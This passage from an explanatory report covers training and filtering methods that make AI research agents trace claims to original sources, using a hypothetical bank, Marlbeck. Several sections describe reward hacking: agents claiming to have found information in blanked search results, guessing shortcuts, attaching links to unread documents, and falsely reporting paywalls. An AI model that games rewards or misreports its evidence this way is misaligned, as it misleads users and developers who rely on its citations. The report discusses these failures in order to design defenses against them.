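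Instructions can also tell a model how to search. In *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) explained search operators to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. These included "site:", which limits a search to one website, and "after:", which limits it to recent pages. Even with these instructions, the model used operators in fewer than 10% of its queries. Newer models may need less prompting. In the recordings described earlier, GPT-5.4 Thinking restricted over half of its follow-up queries to one site.

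### Showing the model one report per chain

Unlike an instruction, a filter can remove copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues built a filter for a system that keeps learning from the news. In that system, an LLM judge reads the reports of a claim and decides whether to accept it, and a small model then trains on the accepted claims. The filter uses shared wording and the novelty test to sort the reports into copy chains, and shows the judge only the earliest report from each chain.

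To test it, the researchers inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles. They spread the false ones in four ways and recorded what share of them each judge accepted:

| How the false claim spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, filtered | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints at other outlets | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Rewrites by a language model | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
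| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Two sources that agreed on the falsehood | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The first row overstates how well the filter works, because the researchers originally found those reprints with the same software that the filter uses to link them. The rewrites don't have this problem.

The filter also made the judges accept fewer true claims. The share fell by 2.4 percentage points for phi4, from 51% to 49%, and by 10 points for Llama 3.2, from 34% to 24%, because repetition had also made Llama 3.2 more likely to accept true claims. A developer who wants to limit both kinds of mistake might reasonably use the filter with phi4 and look for a better judge than Llama 3.2.

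In an earlier simulation with single-sentence reports, the researchers also tried the filter with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all four judges, the filter lowered the acceptance of copied falsehoods by 10 to 24 points and the acceptance of truths by at most 4.2 points. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash least because that model usually accepted the first report it was given, and removing the others can't correct that.

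A single missed copy can undo much of the benefit, because the judge counts it as a second source. If the filter recognises 92% of copies and its misses are independent, the probability that it misses at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 0.57. The misses may do less harm in practice. When phi4 rewrote each of 20 articles ten times, the filter missed 6% of the rewrites. If those misses had been independent, the filter would have missed at least one rewrite for 46% of the articles. It did so for only 15%, because the misses were concentrated in a few articles that were hard to recognise.

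Without the judge, a rule that accepted any claim appearing in two separate chains let through 99% of the falsehoods from colluding sources. It also rejected half of the true claims, because the researchers had assumed that half of all true stories come from a single source.

The filter removes copied reports, so it doesn't catch sources that collude but write separate stories. Suppose two websites agree to report that Marlbeck's managers have fled the country, and each writes its own story with its own invented witnesses. The filter keeps both because neither copied the other, and the judge receives two apparently independent reports. With the filter, Llama 3.2 accepted as many colluding falsehoods as before but fewer truths, so the false share of everything it accepted rose from 23% to 30%. Detecting collusion requires other evidence, such as who owns the two sites and when they published.

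The filter would often help an assistant asked about Marlbeck's losses. It would put the finance website's rewrite in the same chain as the agency's story and keep only the agency's story, so "$14 million" would never reach the model. But if Marlbeck corrected its estimate and the agency reissued its story with one number changed, the filter would discard the new version as a copy, leaving the model with the old figure. The experiment didn't test this case because it sorted the reports of each claim separately. A safer filter would keep the earliest version and add a note of any names or numbers that later versions changed.

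The filter also cannot add a filing that the search missed. It would reduce the 41 articles to the agency's story, and the assistant would still have to look for the filing.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

Two papers from 2024 added source information to training. Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues gave each training document an identifier, trained a model to associate facts with the identifiers, and then fine-tuned it to cite the right identifier when answering a question. This lets a model cite from memory, but it cites the document where it read the claim, which could be a finance website rather than the original source. Ruotong Pan and colleagues attached credibility labels to documents and trained models to take them into account, but the labels had to be determined separately.

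The fine-tuning method that Schuster and colleagues published in 2026 addresses a similar problem without labels. It starts with two copies of one model. The *teacher* never changes, while training adjusts the *student*. Both see pairs of conflicting tables from named sources, and the student also sees each pair with one of the tables repeated. Training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

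*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if they are the same. For two possible answers, if the teacher gives the first a probability of *p* and the student gives it *q*,

D = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Suppose a newspaper lists Sarah Kim as an architect and a private person lists her as an engineer. The teacher gives "architect" a probability of 0.70. The student starts as an identical copy, so it also gives 0.70 and the first term is zero. But when the private person's table appears twice, the student's probability for "architect" drops to 0.40. The second divergence is then 0.18, and the loss is 0.8 × 0.18, or about 0.15. If training raises the 0.40 to 0.65, the loss falls below 0.01.

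The second term therefore teaches the student to answer as if the repeated table had appeared once. On its own, it could also change the student's answers when nothing is repeated, which the first term is meant to prevent. The researchers finished with 200 training steps on the first term alone to further protect the original preferences.

They trained Gemma 3 4B, one of their smallest models, on tables from newspapers and private people, then tested it on governments and social media users, which it had not seen in training. They also added a prompt about credibility, so the results measure the two together:

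| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for the government, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government or no source | 45.9 and 9.6 points | 29.6 and 21.5 points |
| Government or social media user | 33.2 and 7.2 points | 3.4 and 9.1 points |

In the first row, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. The combination clearly worked better than the prompts, and it worked for unfamiliar types of source.

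The method may not work as well on the open web, where copies differ in layout, length and wording. The researchers point out that for identical tables, deleting the duplicates would also have solved the problem. The method also takes the teacher's preferences as the standard, so if the teacher trusts anything on a government website, including Marlbeck's own forecast, the student learns to keep trusting it.

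### Paying for supported answers

According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of training methods for research agents, developers using reinforcement learning usually score an agent on whether its final answer is right and whether its output has the required format. Training on these scores gives the agent no incentive to find the answer in one source rather than another.

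*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) added a score for citations. Its method, C-GRPO, builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts the same question several times and training makes the better attempts more likely.

The training questions require several steps. An invented example is "Which regulator supervises the lender whose chief executive once ran a ferry company?" Before training, a language model splits each question into simple statements. This example has two: the chief executive of some lender once ran a ferry company, and some regulator supervises that lender. For each statement, a judge model then checks whether the agent's answer names the people and organisations involved, whether the cited pages support the statement, and whether the statement connects to the final answer through other supported statements.

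The reward for a wrong answer is zero. For a correct answer it is

0.7 + 0.3 × (share of statements that pass / highest share in the group)

If one correct attempt satisfies four of ten statements and the best attempt satisfies eight, the first gets 0.7 + 0.3 × (4/8) = 0.85 and the best gets 1.

A model with 30 billion parameters scored 20.5% on BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find. Training that rewarded only correct answers lowered its score to 18.9%, while training with the citation reward raised it to 24.8%. These scores are for a longer context than the agent had in training, which gave it more room to search. Agents rewarded only for correct answers learned shortcuts, such as guessing from the last clue without checking the others. With the citation reward, the larger model cited 4.3 pages per answer rather than 3.5, and satisfied 5.2 of about ten statements rather than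 4.0.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the third check from the reward, agents could more easily satisfy statements with facts unrelated to the answer. In the example, an agent could prove that a chief executive had run a ferry company and then name a regulator unconnected to that person's firm. The smaller model's BrowseComp score fell from 17.5% to 15.1% without this check, and to 13.3% when wrong answers could also earn citation points. The researchers also counted at most 20 cited addresses per answer, so that agents could not raise their scores by citing everything.

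This reward would make an assistant more likely to have evidence for what it writes. But it measures whether the cited source supports the claim, so citing a newspaper that repeats a claim from Marlbeck's filing would get the same reward as citing the filing itself.

A citation reward doesn't always improve the answers either. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained an open model to write research reports, switched off the citation reward halfway through one training run and left it on in another. The average score over four benchmarks was 61.2 when the reward was switched off and 60.6 when it was left on. Other parts of the reward already scored the reports in detail, so the citation reward may have had little to add.

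### Paying for restricted searches

Dai and colleagues rewarded their model for using search operators because instructions had failed to make it do so. The reward for an attempt in the right format is a weighted sum of three parts: a judge's verdict on the answer (0.4), the answer's word overlap with the correct answer (0.4), and whether the judge thinks the operators helped (0.2). If the sum is zero, the model still gets 0.1 for having used an operator.

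The share of queries with an operator rose from under 10% to over 75%. Answers improved on some question sets but not others. On Bamboogle, a small set of questions that need several facts, rewarding the use of operators left accuracy almost unchanged, at 65.2% compared with 65.8%. Accuracy rose to 74.3% only when the judge also assessed whether the operators had been useful.

The consolation reward is flawed because an agent can earn it without targeting a relevant site. In the researchers' own example, an agent asked for the city with the Eiffel Tower searches Chinese government websites, finds nothing, answers "Roma" and still receives 0.1. The list of operators also includes AND, so the query "Marlbeck AND losses" qualifies for the reward even though it doesn't restrict the search to any particular site.

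The choice of sites is a more serious problem for tracing. The instructions steered the model towards trusted domains, with Wikipedia as a main example, and the model often searched there in the published cases. When the results mixed up an astronomer called Robert Jonckheere and a psychologist with a similar name, it searched Wikipedia to tell them apart. That is a good way to get the right answer, but it leads to a secondary source. To find Marlbeck's filing, the model would have to learn to identify the right regulator and restrict its search to that regulator's site.

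A restricted search can also exclude the answer. One question was about an old British advertisement for a carpet cleaner. The trained agent searched only Wikipedia, found nothing relevant, removed the restriction and then found the product, 1001. An agent tracing a claim needs to widen its search in the same way when a restricted one fails, because the original source may be on a site that the restriction excludes.

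### Earning the reward without using the evidence

An agent can learn to search, open pages and attach links without any of this affecting its answer. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this *tool-call hacking* in *Proof-of-Use*. They demonstrated it by replacing the contents of search results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher, an agent trained on format and correct answers, still wrote that it had found the information and would now check the next point.

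The researchers also trained a version of DeepResearcher with extra tools. By the end of training, 94.6% of its calls were web searches and only 3.2% opened a page. This is a problem for an agent that has to trace claims, because a search result may show the title of Marlbeck's filing without the figure inside it.

Their remedy requires the agent to declare, after each tool result, whether the result was helpful and, if so, to cite the identifiers of the passages it plans to use. During training, the software sometimes replaces those passages with text on another subject and measures how much this lowers the probability that the agent calls the result helpful. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the agent receives a reward of 0.6 for that step. If it doesn't fall, the agent receives no reward, since it evidently hadn't relied on the passages. Other parts of the reward check that the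 identifiers exist and that the cited passages support the final answer.

The resulting agent answered 67.2% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two documents, compared with 61.7% for DeepResearcher with the same tools. When the resulting agent's search results were blank, it wrote that it had found nothing relevant and would try another tool.

One part of the method could harm tracing. After the agent has called a result unhelpful, the software inserts a passage that a language model wrote to look relevant, whether or not it is true, and rewards the agent for becoming more inclined to call the result helpful. This trains the agent to respond to relevance, but a forged page headed "Original filing" is also relevant, so the agent still needs another way to tell whether a page is genuine.

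### Has anyone rewarded reaching the origin?

No published training run seems to have rewarded a model for finding the original source of a claim. This conclusion is tentative because researchers keep publishing new rewards and the large AI companies keep most of theirs secret.

Recent methods reward other qualities. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) describes separate rewards for the breadth of an agent's searches, its reuse of evidence and the quality of its final answer. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had experts compare 5,651 pairs of research reports and trained a model to write scoring criteria that matched the experts' choices. The model's instructions list accuracy, structure, completeness, reasoning, clarity and tone. The list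 is open-ended, so the model could add a criterion about original sources, but training would do little to encourage this unless the experts had noticed which reports used them.

Some rewards can discourage an assistant from tracing a claim to its source. *Deep Research* (2025), another survey, describes one called IKEA, which gives credit for answering easy questions from memory and penalises unnecessary searches. Once a newspaper has supplied Marlbeck's figure, an assistant trained this way may treat a search for the filing as unnecessary.

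### A reward for finding Marlbeck's filing

A developer could start with a simple reward for the question "How much does Marlbeck expect to lose on bad loans?" The agent earns 0.6 for a correct answer, another 0.1 for citing a page that supports it, and another 0.3 if that page is the filing. It loses 0.01 for each search or page visit. If the answer is wrong, the agent earns nothing for its citations, following the lesson from C-GRPO.

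| Answer | Cited page | Searches and visits | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $41 million | The filing | 4 | 0.96 |
| $41 million | A newspaper copy | 2 | 0.68 |
| $14 million | The finance website | 2 | −0.02 |
| $14 million | The filing | 4 | −0.04 |

Looking for the filing takes two extra steps here, which together reduce the reward by 0.02, and finding it adds 0.3. The agent should therefore try whenever its chance of success is above about 7%. If the developer set the penalty above 0.15 per step, the search would never be worthwhile, and the agent would learn to stop at the newspaper.

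The agent could cheat by taking the figure from the newspaper and attaching a link to the filing. To prevent this, the software should give the 0.3 reward only if its log shows that the agent opened the filing and retrieved the relevant passage. It can also use the replacement test from Ma and colleagues. In some training runs, the stored copy of the filing would contain "$52 million" instead of "$41 million". An agent that reads the filing will report the new figure or mention that the newspapers' figure differs, while one that only added the link will still answer "$41 million" without comment.

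Even with these checks, the reward goes wrong when the filing is unavailable or is not the best source. The table leaves out search costs, and its first row assumes that the developer checks only the link and not the log:

| Situation | Best answer | Its reward | Worse answer | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filing is behind a paywall | $41 million, citing a newspaper and explaining that the filing would not open | 0.7 | $41 million, with a link to the unread filing | 1.0 |
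| Marlbeck hid half its bad loans | An auditor's estimate of $82 million, citing the audit | 0 | $41 million stated as fact, citing the filing | 1.0 |
| Marlbeck later corrected its estimate to $46 million | $46 million, citing the correction | 0 | $41 million, citing the first filing | 1.0 |
| The user asks whether Marlbeck may collapse | Yes, citing an analyst's review of its finances | 0.7 | Yes, citing only the filing, which does not address the question | 0.9 |

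Checking the log removes the advantage of linking to an unread document, but an honest agent still scores only 0.7 when no agent could have done better. The developer could award the missing 0.3 to an agent that names the filing, reports that the filing would not open and links to the copy it read. The software then has to confirm the paywall, or agents will learn to report one whenever a search becomes difficult. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) describes a tool that makes a similar check. When an agent requests a research paper, the tool checks whether the download is a PDF, which catches login pages sent in its place. The developer would also need to know in advance which documents are behind paywalls, because an agent could otherwise request a broken address and receive the 0.3.

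If the developer takes every correct answer from the filing, which leaves out the hidden loans, training teaches the model to repeat whatever Marlbeck told its regulator. With a better answer key, the model would get full marks for "Marlbeck told its regulator $41 million, but an auditor estimates $82 million". Before the audit exists, it would get full marks for attributing the $41 million estimate to Marlbeck, and fewer for stating it as a fact.

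The key needs dates to handle corrections. The correction is the origin of the $46 million figure, so an agent that finds it should get the full reward when the user wants the current estimate. The training set should also include questions about what Marlbeck first told its regulator. Otherwise the agent may learn to always choose the newest document.

In the last row, the filing is the wrong place to look, for the same reason that doctors prefer reviews to single trials. The 0.3 should go to the analyst's review.

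After these repairs, training rewards the right source for each question, which is sometimes the filing and sometimes not. Deciding which source is right for thousands of questions is expensive, so a cheaper method is to create artificial chains of sources. A developer could take real filings, have a language model write an agency story about each one, along with several copies and a rewrite with one wrong number, and put them all in a private search engine. The developer would then know the origin in every case and could add paywalls, corrections and contradicting audits.

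An agent trained only on such chains might copy the habits of the model that wrote them, or learn to always choose the regulator's page. The developer should therefore include questions where a local reporter's article is the right source, and test the agent on real chains from another field, such as health news. If it stops at a university's press release, it has learned where filings are kept without learning how to trace a claim.
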